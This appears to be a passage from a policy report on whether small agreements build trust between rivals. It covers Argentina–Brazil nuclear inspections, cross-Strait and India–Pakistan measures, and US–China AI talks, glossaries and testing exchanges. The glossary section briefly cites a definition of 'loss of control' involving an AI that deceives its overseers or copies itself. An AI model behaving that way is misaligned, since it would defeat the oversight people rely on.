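Both countries had new presidents by 1990, and foreign observers feared that Carlos Menem of Argentina and Fernando Collor of Brazil would let the cooperation lapse. Instead, they agreed that November on a common system of accounting for nuclear material and on reciprocal inspections. In Washington in 1989, by contrast, a new administration had paused to reconsider Gorbachev, and the difference helps in judging Wheeler's theory of trust between leaders. Menem and Collor's predecessors, Alfonsín and Sarney, shared no language and spoke irregularly, but Ricupero described real solidarity between them. Former officials thought that Tancredo Neves, who died before he could take office as Brazil's president in 1985, would have moved more slowly than Sarney. Alfonsín and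 Sarney's friendship probably affected the pace of cooperation, but by 1990 the committee and the technicians could carry on without it.

In July 1991 the two governments signed an agreement at Guadalajara, Mexico, that prohibited any nuclear explosive device and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Its inspectors from each country check plants in the other. Each plant has to report how much uranium or plutonium it holds, receives and sends out, and inspectors compare the reports with what they find. If a plant received 500 kilograms and could account for only 490, it would have to explain the other 10.

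According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the agreement took effect on 12 December 1991, after both parliaments had approved it. A further agreement among Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA extended international safeguards (inspection and accounting) to all of the two countries' nuclear material. It took effect in March 1994, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

By late 1992 ABACC had reportedly received opening inventories of all nuclear material and design information for every facility, and it had sent inspectors to both enrichment plants (Redick 2017). By mid-September 1993 it had reportedly visited slightly fewer than half of the 60 facilities, though Argentine sources said it finished the initial inspections by the end of the year (Redick 2017).

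An exploiter would have lost a great deal at this step, because it would have had to declare its uranium and open its enrichment plant to engineers from the rival state, or else build a second programme with a secret supply of uranium. This was the first nuclear step that a government bent on a bomb would clearly have wanted to avoid, and it was also the high-stakes bargain itself. The earlier steps had not separated reciprocators from exploiters, so they can't have prepared the bargain in the way Kydd's theory describes. They contributed a committee that met three times a year, technicians who had been inside each other's plants, and a procedure for warning the other government before an announcement. The United States had also encouraged, and sometimes paid for, joint training in nuclear accounting. This matches the route in which easy cooperation leads to hard cooperation by providing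 tools and contacts.

### Generals, debts and American pressure

Military presidents settled the river dispute, signed the 1980 agreement and exchanged the first private warning, so the return to civilian rule, a popular explanation for the cooperation, explains only its second half. Pereira (2017) divides the process into three periods and finds that military officials led the dialogue until 1982 and that civilians later deepened it and built its institutions.

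Civilian rule affected who could object to nuclear cooperation. Argentina's armed forces had lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982 and were facing trials for their crimes in power, so they could not stop Alfonsín. Sarney had become president only because Neves died, and he relied on the army's support. Ricupero believed Sarney would have held back if General Leônidas Pires Gonçalves, the army minister, had actively opposed him. This helps explain why Argentina made most of the proposals and Brazil took years to accept them.

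The economic crisis explains the timing of the last steps rather well. Both countries had high inflation and heavy foreign debts, nuclear budgets were shrinking, and finance ministries argued that secretive programmes discouraged foreign investors. Menem and Collor won office on promises to fix the economy. But an exploiter short of money would have had the same reasons to cut its nuclear programme, and the same problem arises in interpreting Gorbachev's concessions. A lack of money could explain idle plants, but creating an inspection agency also took a wish to convince others that the programmes were peaceful.

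A 1978 American law cut off nuclear supplies to countries that refused inspection of all their facilities. Argentina and Brazil regarded the NPT as unfair because it let five powers keep their bombs, and they found it easier to open their plants to each other than to join. An American congressman, Paul Findley, had proposed mutual inspections to both governments in 1977. Brazil rejected the idea at once, but Argentina took it up and kept returning to it. American diplomats later promoted it as an acceptable alternative to the NPT.

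Pressure of this kind changes the payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma table, where cheating never gains a state more than 2. If outsiders would detect cheating and impose a penalty larger than that, even an exploiter would do better to comply, whatever its neighbour did. Mutual inspection would then require little trust between the neighbours. American pressure had its limits, though, since it had earlier pushed both countries into secret enrichment. Ornstein said that Argentina started work at Pilcaniyeu because the Carter administration had refused to supply enriched uranium for its research reactor and for one it was building in Peru.

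### How much was there to fear?

The most damaging objection to using this case as a model is that neither side was very afraid of the other getting a bomb. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) summarizes the Rio meeting in these terms, describing a political rivalry that never became a nuclear one, whereas earlier writers had seen a nuclear rivalry that turned into cooperation.

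Argentina and Brazil had taken turns holding a shared seat on the IAEA's governing board since 1962, and in the 1960s they worked together against restrictions on their nuclear work in the treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Ornstein said that Brazil's secret programme didn't surprise Argentina, because Brazil's nuclear agreement with West Germany left little room for home-grown technology and Brazil was unlikely to accept that limit. Spektor (2015) reports in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* that some Brazilian officers favoured a future weapons programme but were never dominant, and that the navy, which won the struggle for control of nuclear work, argued against weapons and wanted reactors for submarines.

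Some fear did exist. Luiz Felipe Lampreia, then spokesman for Brazil's foreign ministry, said that Argentina's 1978 announcement of its plutonium plant may have caused the greatest anxiety in the relationship. Castro Neves said that visits by Brazilian technicians soon eased it, partly because they saw how small the plant was. In 1985 Leônidas claimed that Argentina could test a bomb at any time, and officers told the foreign minister that Brazil's ammunition would last five hours in a war with Argentina. The diplomats who heard these claims thought them absurd or suspected that the military wanted money. Ornstein remembered that Argentine officers expected the Brazilians to walk to Buenos Aires.

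If trust was already high, the small steps added little. In the stag hunt table, a state loses 2 when its rival cheats. A state with 80% trust could accept a loss of up to 8 and still do better by cooperating, so Argentina and Brazil may have been ready for inspections long before they signed. Disagreement inside Brazil, the unfinished river dispute and the wish not to freeze an inferior position held them back. Mallea and Spektor's collaborators dispute that this made success automatic. They point out that Argentina could have escalated the quarrel over Itaipu instead of sending Camilión to negotiate, and that the Pilcaniyeu announcement could have badly damaged relations. That is true, but restraint is easier when the rival's plant is too small to threaten anyone.

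### Two AI rivals compared

The United States and China share some of these conditions. Their scientists meet at conferences and read each other's work, as Argentine and Brazilian nuclear scientists did. Agencies in both countries can ask for more money by saying the rival is ahead, so officials may discount such warnings, as the diplomats in Brasília did. Either president could invite the other's experts into a laboratory, but this would reassure the other country mainly if the host would then find it hard to refuse a more intrusive request.

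A tour of a data centre would probably reveal less than the one at Pilcaniyeu, because visitors can count the computers but can't see what they are training. Nuclear inspectors are helped by the fact that a kilogram of uranium can be in only one place, whereas a developer can copy a trained AI model and keep the copy anywhere. An agency built like ABACC would therefore have to count something else, such as chips or the computing used in large training runs.

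An AI agreement would also require governments to give up more. Argentina and Brazil gave up weapons that neither had built, at a time when they could barely afford their nuclear plants. A limit on AI development would restrict systems that companies already sell and armed forces already want. Brazil resisted mutual inspection until it had caught up. A government that believed it was behind in AI would have the same reason to refuse, and one that believed it was ahead would be reluctant to give up its lead.

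Argentina and Brazil had also settled their worst dispute before they took up nuclear matters, whereas Washington and Beijing remain divided over Taiwan. Both South American governments were trying to satisfy a stronger country that could deny them fuel and equipment. No outside power has similar leverage over both the United States and China.

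## Easy cooperation that led no further: the Taiwan Strait, and India and Pakistan

Argentina and Brazil settled their worst quarrel before they cooperated on nuclear matters. Beijing and Taipei have never settled whether Taiwan is part of China, and India and Pakistan have fought over Kashmir since 1947. Both pairs made many small agreements anyway, but neither went on to make a large one. Some of the small agreements still work, and others broke down along with the wider relationship.

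### Economics before politics

Taiwan has had its own government since 1949, when the losing side in China's civil war retreated there. Beijing doesn't recognise that government, so the two sides negotiate through nominally private bodies. Ma Ying-jeou of the Kuomintang, the party that favoured closer ties with China, became Taiwan's president in May 2008, and talks resumed the next month after a long break. Both sides relied on the "1992 consensus", an oral understanding that there is only one China, though each side could define it in its own way.

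Taiwan Today's *Ma spotlights legacy of Koo-Wang talks* (2013) reports Ma saying that his government put economics before politics and dealt first with matters that were urgent or easy to solve. Senior Chinese officials also said that economics should come first, according to the Taipei Times (2008).

In November 2008 the two sides signed agreements on flights, shipping, post and food-safety alerts. The flight agreement raised the weekly limit from 36 round trips to 108, according to Romberg, an American analyst of cross-Strait relations. By 2013 there were 616 direct flights a week. China Daily's *Mainland, Taiwan negotiators review their achievements* (2015) counted 23 agreements from 11 rounds of talks.

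The most important was the Economic Cooperation Framework Agreement of June 2010, a trade deal that Taiwan's chief negotiator had called the tougher part of the easy agenda. Beijing agreed to cut tariffs on 539 Taiwanese products, and Taipei on 267 mainland products. Beijing also promised to do its best to spare Taiwan's weaker industries.

In 2013 the two sides signed another pact to open their service industries to each other. On 18 March 2014, after Kuomintang legislators tried to push the pact past the opposition, students occupied Taiwan's parliament. They stayed for more than three weeks in a protest known as the Sunflower Movement, and Taiwan never ratified the pact.

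Political contact continued for a while. In February 2014 the heads of the two governments' agencies for cross-Strait affairs set up their first direct channel since 1949, according to *Taiwan and China Agree to Enhance Communication*, a report by the USCC, an advisory commission to the US Congress. Ma met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Singapore in November 2015, the first meeting between leaders of the two sides since 1949. They signed nothing, but agreed to set up a hotline between the two agencies, and it opened the next month.

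Tsai Ing-wen of the opposition Democratic Progressive Party won the presidential election in January 2016. At her inauguration in May she did not endorse the 1992 consensus, and Beijing broke off official contact. Chinese officials also stopped using the new hotline.

### What eight years left unchanged

China's military preparations continued throughout. The Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese forces estimated that China had about 1,000 short-range ballistic missiles opposite Taiwan shortly before Ma took office, and about 1,200 in its total stock near the end of his presidency. Ma raised the missiles with Xi in Singapore, and by his account Xi replied that they weren't aimed at Taiwan. Removing some of them would have been a credible sign that China didn't mean to coerce Taiwan, because a government that did would have wanted to keep them.

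Taiwanese identity kept strengthening too. The Election Study Center at Taiwan's National Chengchi University regularly asks people whether they consider themselves Taiwanese, Chinese or both. The share answering only "Taiwanese" was about 18% in 1992, 48% in 2008 and 61% in 2014. The share rose roughly two percentage points a year both before Ma's presidency and during most of it, so the agreements neither reversed the trend nor obviously accelerated it.

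Identity is a poor measure of trust, because someone can feel Taiwanese and still expect Beijing to keep its word. A closer measure is a question in surveys for Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, which asked whether Beijing was hostile to Taiwan's government. Through much of Ma's presidency, about half of respondents said that it was. According to *The United States Security Partnership with Taiwan*, a 2016 Brookings paper, Ma's policy brought prosperity and less friction, but the public became more worried that economic dependence was a "slippery slope to unification".

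The danger of war probably fell during these years. The political scientist Scott Kastner concludes that growing trade, China's military rise and changing Taiwanese views helped to stabilise the relationship without fundamentally transforming it. The Belfer Center, summarising his research, calls the dispute over sovereignty "intractable". Ma could fairly claim success if his aim was a quieter Strait, but the quiet depended on Taiwanese voters continuing to elect presidents who accepted the 1992 consensus.

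### Whether easy steps bred suspicion

Ma and Xi followed the same rule for different reasons. Ma promised no unification, no independence and no use of force, so dealing with easy matters first let him avoid the hard one. Beijing expected the easy matters to lead to the hard one. In December 2008 China's president, Hu Jintao, proposed talks on a peace agreement and on military confidence-building. In October 2013 Xi told Ma's envoy that the two sides couldn't keep passing their political differences from one generation to the next. The Taipei Times (2014) reported that Randall Schriver, a former American official, left talks in Beijing with the impression that Chinese leaders saw the trade agreements as a means to an end.

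Some Taiwanese therefore had reason to become more suspicious as the offers improved. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 40% chance that Beijing is a reciprocator, which here means that it would leave Taiwan's status alone. A reciprocator might offer lopsided tariff cuts half the time, while a government using trade to bring about unification might offer them 80% of the time. When the offer comes, the voter's trust should fall to

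0.40 × 0.50 / (0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.80) = 0.20 / 0.68 ≈ 29%.

An easy step raised trust very little in the earlier examples, but here a generous step lowers it, because a side that plans to exploit the other has more reason to be generous than a side that doesn't.

Trade can also make a voter more cautious without changing their opinion of Beijing. In the stag hunt table, the trust a state needs to cooperate rises from 50% to 67% if growing dependence doubles its loss from being cheated. A voter whose trust stayed at 55% would support the early agreements and reject the later ones.

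Brown (2009), in *New Economic Challenges*, describes a "storm of opposition protest" when the two governments were only planning the trade framework. Taiwan had not yet experienced its effects, so the protesters must have been reacting to what they feared would follow. A former student protester wrote in the Taipei Times (2023) that the main aim in 2014 was to stop China from using economic coercion to achieve unification. Richard Bush, a former American envoy for Taiwan affairs, had warned of the opposite problem, that Taiwan might come to think Beijing's intentions benign (Taipei Times, 2013).

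Other evidence suggests that distrust of Beijing only partly explains the protests. World Politics Review's *Taiwan's Sunflower Movement Chooses Democracy Over China Trade Pact* argues that fear of China wasn't the main motive. The former protester also says that the secrecy of the talks mattered as much as the pact's content. *Sunshine Heats Up Taiwan Politics, Affects PRC Tactics* identifies a parliamentary manoeuvre as the immediate trigger. Turton (2015), in *Richard Bush on the Sunflowers*, quotes Bush's estimate that the public preferred economic engagement with China by about 55% to 45%, though Turton thinks Bush's assumptions were out of date.

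Taiwan's legislature had recently approved trade agreements with New Zealand and Singapore, so legislators weren't opposed to freer trade in general. But those economies are much smaller than China's, so a shopkeeper who feared competition would also have worried more about China. Fear of unification therefore probably explains the strength of activists' opposition better than it explains the views of the whole public. As in the earlier example of the senators, a determined minority could stop a policy that most people accepted.

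In Argentina and Brazil, an official who wanted to keep a weapons option had reason to avoid the presidential visits, because they would make it harder to refuse inspections later. Taiwanese opponents of trade with the mainland similarly worried that it would make unification harder to refuse. Argentina and Brazil could both accept where the visits were leading, but few Taiwanese wanted unification on Beijing's terms. Remarks published by Brookings suggested that trade need not lead there if Taiwan was clear about its political and security interests. That might have reassured more people if Beijing had also accepted that cooperation could stop short of unification.

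### A list every January

India and Pakistan agreed on 31 December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Indian Defense News' *India, Pakistan Exchange List of Nuclear Installations* (2026) traces the pact to Pakistan's fear of an attack on its enrichment plant at Kahuta. Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and a large Indian military exercise in 1986 made Pakistan worry that India would do the same.

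Every 1 January, India and Pakistan give each other the latitude and longitude of the nuclear sites that the pact covers. They did so again on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after fighting each other (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities*, 2026). It was the 35th exchange in a row, according to India's state broadcaster (News On AIR, *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement*, 2026). They also exchanged lists of prisoners that day (Syed, *Pakistan, India swap lists of nuclear sites, prisoners*, 2026).

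Such a long record should be only weak evidence of intentions. Attacking a reactor could spread radioactive material across the region and invite an attack in return, so an exploiter has almost as much reason as a reciprocator to keep the pact. The lists are secret, and neither side inspects the other's sites to check that its list is complete. Both countries have meanwhile continued to develop their nuclear forces. The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* (2026) reports an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that India had 190 warheads in January 2026, up from 180 a year earlier, and may have deployed 12 of them.

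### Lahore and Kargil

In February 1999 India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, travelled by bus to Lahore to meet his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif. They signed a declaration promising to work harder to resolve their disputes, including Kashmir, and to reduce the risk of accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But Pakistani soldiers were already moving onto heights on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir, near the town of Kargil. India discovered them in May, and the two armies fought until July.

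How much Sharif knew about the operation remains disputed. If he knew, he was using the declaration as cover, as anyone planning to exploit India's trust could have done. If he didn't, the Indians may have judged him correctly and still misjudged Pakistan, because the army could act without him. Suppose an Indian official had thought it 80% likely that Sharif meant what he signed, and 40% likely that the army would follow a prime minister who meant it. The official should then have put the chance that Pakistan would keep to the declaration at only 32%. Vajpayee's journey could give India more reason to believe Sharif was sincere, but it had little bearing on whether the army would follow him.

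Some of the practical work survived the war. A memorandum signed at Lahore in 1999 had provided for advance notice of ballistic missile tests, and the two governments made this a formal agreement in 2005, even though Kargil had damaged whatever trust the meeting had created.

### The water treaty

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 was a much larger bargain. The border drawn at independence in 1947 cut across the Indus river system, and in April 1948 India stopped the flow into some canals serving Pakistan, as Hindustan Times' *Pact born out of Partition* recounts. The World Bank helped the two countries divide the six main rivers. India got the three eastern rivers, and Pakistan got most of the use of the three western ones, which carry about 80% of the system's water. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers, but the treaty limits how much water they can hold back.

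India lies upstream, so it has an opportunity to exploit Pakistan that the nuclear pact doesn't offer. It still stayed in the Indus Waters Treaty for more than six decades, through several wars. Neither that record nor the regular meetings of the two countries' water commissioners brought an agreement on Kashmir any closer. This fits Ide's finding that environmental agreements do little where reconciliation hasn't begun.

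On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India put the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably abjures its support for cross-border terrorism", according to the Indian decision quoted in *The river in between* (Khan, 2026). Pakistan hadn't broken its promises about water. India suspended the treaty, as Downs and Jones would expect, to put pressure on Pakistan where it would hurt most.

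Legal proceedings under the treaty didn't get India to end its suspension. Pakistan already had a case before a court of arbitration in The Hague about the design of Indian dams, and it asked the court to rule on the suspension as well. On 31 August 2026 the court held that the treaty remained in force and ordered India to halt part of one project. India rejected the ruling, as it had rejected the court's earlier decisions. Ranjan, in *India and Pakistan's water treaty was active for more than six decades*, points out that the court can't compel India to comply, although its ruling may help Pakistan win diplomatic support.

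India can't yet cut off the rivers either, because storing or diverting much of the western rivers' water would take years of construction. Outlook India's *India-Pakistan Water Row* reports that India has flushed silt from its dams without Pakistan's consent and revived a barrage it shelved in 1987. In November 2026 a Pakistani minister visiting Delhi for a regional forum said he would discuss the treaty if India invited him to talks, according to The New Indian Express' *Pak minister seeks India's invitation for talks on Indus Waters Treaty* (2026). India's foreign ministry had just said there was "absolutely no change" in its position.

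### Why some cooperation outlasts the quarrel

India and Pakistan still exchange lists of their nuclear facilities, though this has not led to cooperation on anything else, while the conflict over Kashmir led India to suspend the Indus Waters Treaty. Whether cooperation lasts seems to depend more on what one side could achieve by stopping it than on how much the cooperation matters. The usual explanation is that the exchange lasted because the lists are trivial and the treaty did not because water is important, but some trivial contacts across the Taiwan Strait ended too.

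Suppose that if a government cancels an agreement, it loses b and its rival loses B. If the government counts each unit its rival loses as a gain of k, it benefits from cancelling when kB is greater than b. When both sides would lose the same amount, k has to exceed 1, so the government must care more about hurting its rival than about avoiding the same loss itself. If the rival would lose ten times as much, k only has to exceed 0.1.

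| Measure | Who would lose most if it stopped | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of nuclear sites | Both about equally | Both governments handed them over in January 2026 |
| Hotline between Indian and Pakistani army headquarters | Both about equally | Both armies used it to stop the fighting in May 2025 |
| Indus Waters Treaty | Pakistan | India suspended it in April 2025 |
| Tariff cuts in the 2010 trade framework | Taiwan | Beijing withdrew some of them in 2024 |
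| Hotline between the two cross-Strait agencies | Both in an emergency | Beijing stopped using it in 2016 |

The cross-Strait hotline fits the pattern less well. Beijing could have needed it in an emergency as much as Taipei did, but using it also meant treating Taiwan's government as an equal. By refusing to answer, Beijing withheld recognition that Taipei valued. A channel that confers status is therefore easier to use as a bargaining tool than one between states that already recognise each other.

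These are only five measures, and three are between India and Pakistan, so the pattern is suggestive at best. If it holds more widely, easy agreements are most likely to survive when neither side can use them as leverage. But each side also learns the least about its rival's intentions from such agreements.

### The case for preventing accidents

Defenders of confidence-building measures can reply to this criticism that a hotline or a list of reactors is meant to keep errors from worsening a crisis, and that it can work without either side changing its opinion of the other. On this view, the 1988 pact has succeeded if no Indian or Pakistani pilot has bombed a reactor by mistake, even though it has not led to a settlement over Kashmir. The same reasoning would apply to an incident channel for AI.

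A small reduction in risk can matter a lot when crises recur. Suppose each crisis carries a 2% chance that an accident leads to a much larger war, and that cooperative measures halve that chance. Over five crises, the chance of at least one such war falls from about 9.6% to 4.9%. India and Pakistan have had about five serious crises since 1999.

Showing that the measures reduce the risk is much harder. Neither country is known to have deliberately attacked the other's nuclear sites in any of those crises, but both had nuclear weapons, so fear of retaliation could also explain their restraint. The best evidence comes from occasions when something went wrong.

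In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. The two countries' agreement to give advance notice of missile tests covered only ballistic missiles. India didn't publicly admit the mistake for two days, and Pakistan complained that it hadn't been told immediately. The incident didn't escalate, but the confidence-building measures had little to do with that.

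The fighting of 7–10 May 2025 gives more support to the defenders. Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart on the afternoon of 10 May, and they agreed to stop firing that day. Outside governments, especially the United States, were pressing both sides to stop, so the hotline may have served only to settle the details. Even then it was useful, because the two armies still had to agree on a time.

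The same fighting tested the ban on attacking nuclear sites. Reports had claimed that India struck Kirana Hills, a site with links to Pakistan's nuclear programme. The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026) reports that General Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, denied that it was a target. He said an Indian drone searching for radars near the Sargodha air base may have come down there after failing to find one. If so, the ban may have influenced what India chose to attack, but it couldn't keep a stray drone from landing there. A prompt call to explain the mistake might have mattered more than the list.

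Chauhan also said that Sargodha remained cleared for further strikes after Pakistan asked for talks, because India wanted to deliver the last blow. The hotline let the two armies arrange an end to the fighting while each was still trying to win it. That supports the defenders' modest claim, but not the larger hopes that politicians have attached to such measures. In 2012, for example, Ma said that the 16 agreements signed by then could be seen as part of a broadly defined peace agreement, according to Focus Taiwan.

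## American–Chinese agreement on AI terms and testing methods

Agreeing on definitions requires even less of two rivals than exchanging lists of reactors. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial, or Track II, dialogue on AI and national security. Experts from each country take part, and the results bind neither government. There had been 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

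### Two glossaries

The two teams decided to define the same terms separately rather than write a common text. The American experts published their list on 30 August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026, according to the Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). The Chinese experts published Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) and two supplements in 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that the teams put forward 20 terms for AI risks at a meeting in Munich in February 2025 and each defined nine of them. Each side can read the other's definitions without accepting them, and the American experts stress that their own are not official.

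Some terms differ in ways that could matter in a crisis. The American experts define "loss of control" as humans being unable to direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the military lawyer Li Qiang reports that Chinese writing has no settled definition and proposes one. Under his definition, humans have lost control if they can't effectively oversee a system and intervene, or if the system fails to pursue the goals they intended. By the second criterion, a faulty system could be out of control even if its operator could switch it off. He also includes cases where terrorists learn from a model how to build weapons, which most safety researchers would call misuse.

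Li suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. The "effective control" test requires that the state ordered the particular acts. The "overall control" test requires only that the state pays or trains the group and also organises or plans its operations. If an AI agent broke into a computer network while doing a job that its developer had planned, the developer would have had overall control of the agent but not effective control, since nobody ordered the break-in. Two governments that used different tests would disagree about whether the agent had gone out of control.

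Helping to write a glossary reveals almost nothing about motives, since a side that plans to exploit the other has as much reason to join in as one that plans to reciprocate. The experts also can't commit their governments. The glossaries are better evidence that easy cooperation can build contacts, because the Munich meeting took place less than a month after President Trump returned to office, while the official talks the two governments had begun in 2024 lapsed.

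### One technology, two names

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). They formally established the dialogue when Xi visited Washington in September. The table compares the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the official Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

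| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese-language text that state television published, 央视新闻's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), uses 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for AI, so translation doesn't explain the difference. Trump has said that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and he wrote after the talks that Xi seemed to like the new name.

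China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied the terms in the American account. It had been asked about them, according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports the ministry's reply that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording". The ministry added that all parties could discuss the matter and seek consensus, which suggests that Xi had not already agreed.

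The disagreement has not harmed either side so far. Each government uses its own name for the same dialogue. China's preference for "AI" is poor evidence about its aims, since even a government with entirely peaceful plans might not want to use a term coined by a foreign president.

The name would matter more in a binding agreement. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses people at almost every mental task, while Trump uses it for AI in general. A promise to limit "super intelligence" could therefore apply to systems that companies already sell or only to systems that nobody has built. Negotiators would have to agree on which meaning applies before either side could complain about a breach.

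Two governments can also use the same words and mean different things. In May Trump and Xi both endorsed "strategic stability", but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that they define it differently. The American experts in the Brookings dialogue use the term for a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using force. The September texts apply it to the whole relationship, "on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity". A glossary is more useful here than in the quarrel over "super intelligence", because the difference is harder to notice.

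### When a definition becomes a bargain

The American and Chinese entries on autonomous weapons differ in ways that could lead to a dispute over which weapons to restrict. The American experts use the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, including weapons that an operator can override. The Chinese experts repeat their government's proposal to divide such weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, works without any human control throughout its mission, can't be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns to behave in ways that people can't predict.

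The next table applies both entries to four imaginary drones, assuming that a weapon must have all five traits to be unacceptable.

| Drone | Autonomous by the American definition? | Unacceptable by the Chinese one? |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot chooses every target remotely | No | No |
| It finds and attacks radars, and an operator can recall it | Yes | No |
| It finds and attacks radars, and nobody can recall it | Yes | No |
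| It attacks anyone it meets, can't be stopped and changes its behaviour unpredictably | Yes | Yes |

This difference does no harm in a glossary, but it would matter if both governments promised not to deploy "autonomous weapons". Under the American definition, they would give up drones that could win battles, and each would be tempted to keep some while the other complied, which would make the promise a collaboration problem. Under the Chinese category, they would give up only a weapon that might attack its owner's troops. Few generals would want one anyway, so the promise would be close to a coordination problem. Each government would also learn less from the other's signature on this narrower promise, because even a government that planned to exploit the other would readily sign it.

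Neither entry is a negotiating offer. The American definition comes from a directive that regulates these weapons without banning them, and the Chinese team warns that general prohibitions may undermine legitimate defence. But a government that expected to benefit from such weapons would have reason to argue for the narrower wording, and its rival would find it hard to tell whether it was arguing in good faith.

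Defining "frontier AI model" could raise the same problem for a development limit. Before the 2026 talks, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on a definition, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Suppose one country's largest training run uses ten units of computing power and the other's uses four. A threshold of five units would restrict only the first country, while a threshold of three would restrict both. If the second country's models performed nearly as well with less computing power, the first country would want to define frontier models by their abilities, and the two would then need a test that both accepted.

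### From Geneva to Bessent's speech

The first official talks on AI grew out of a November 2023 meeting between the two leaders, at which both governments recognised the need for them (Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025)). Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that officials from the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

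The Geneva channel did not survive the change of American administration in January 2025. The nuclear committee that Argentina and Brazil created survived a change of president in both countries, but it met every 120 days and had practical work to do, while the AI talks produced no joint project for officials to continue. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says that the Geneva meeting stalled and recommends that future delegations pair senior officials with technical experts. Specialists from the weapons laboratories helped the diplomats in this way in Geneva in 1987, before the American and Soviet governments agreed to the joint nuclear test measurements of 1988.

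Chinese scholars made similar suggestions before the 2026 talks. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports a Tsinghua expert's view that a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and that the two sides should try narrower projects, including discussions of terminology and technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, hopes that talks on the ethical and legal problems of AI will help build mutual trust. He expects difficulties with verification and a lack of strategic trust to keep hindering military agreements, so he advises starting with less sensitive matters.

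On 10 November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He was speaking a week before a further Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was an American expectation, and the Chinese text of September mentioned an exchange of views but no work on testing. Bessent also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

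Washington had already set limits on the dialogue. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, as saying it must not "drift toward global governance". An exchange of best practices falls well within that limit, and a government could share its testing practices without letting anyone else run a test. Such an exchange is also close to what MacCarthy and Schonander recommend. They want the talks to cover cyber threats, help with making weapons, and unreliable systems, and to leave out export controls, policy on openly published models, and access to American models.

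### What institutes already test together

To test a model, researchers give it a set of tasks and count how many it completes. The score also depends on the researchers, because a model usually does better with clear instructions, useful software and several attempts. Two teams can therefore get different scores from the same model. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid needs to know how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed.

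Allied governments have begun to work on this problem. Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, and China was not a founding member. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led pilot tests of a model that Meta had already published and found that small differences in method could change the results. Also in 2024, the American and British institutes tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. Chinese institutions formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in 2025.

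Allies can share unreleased models partly because they have little fear of what the others will do with them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a 2025 paper by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, considers whether joint research between countries without that confidence would advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that research on verification and agreement on shared protocols may be suitable for rivals.

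### Ranking the forms of cooperation

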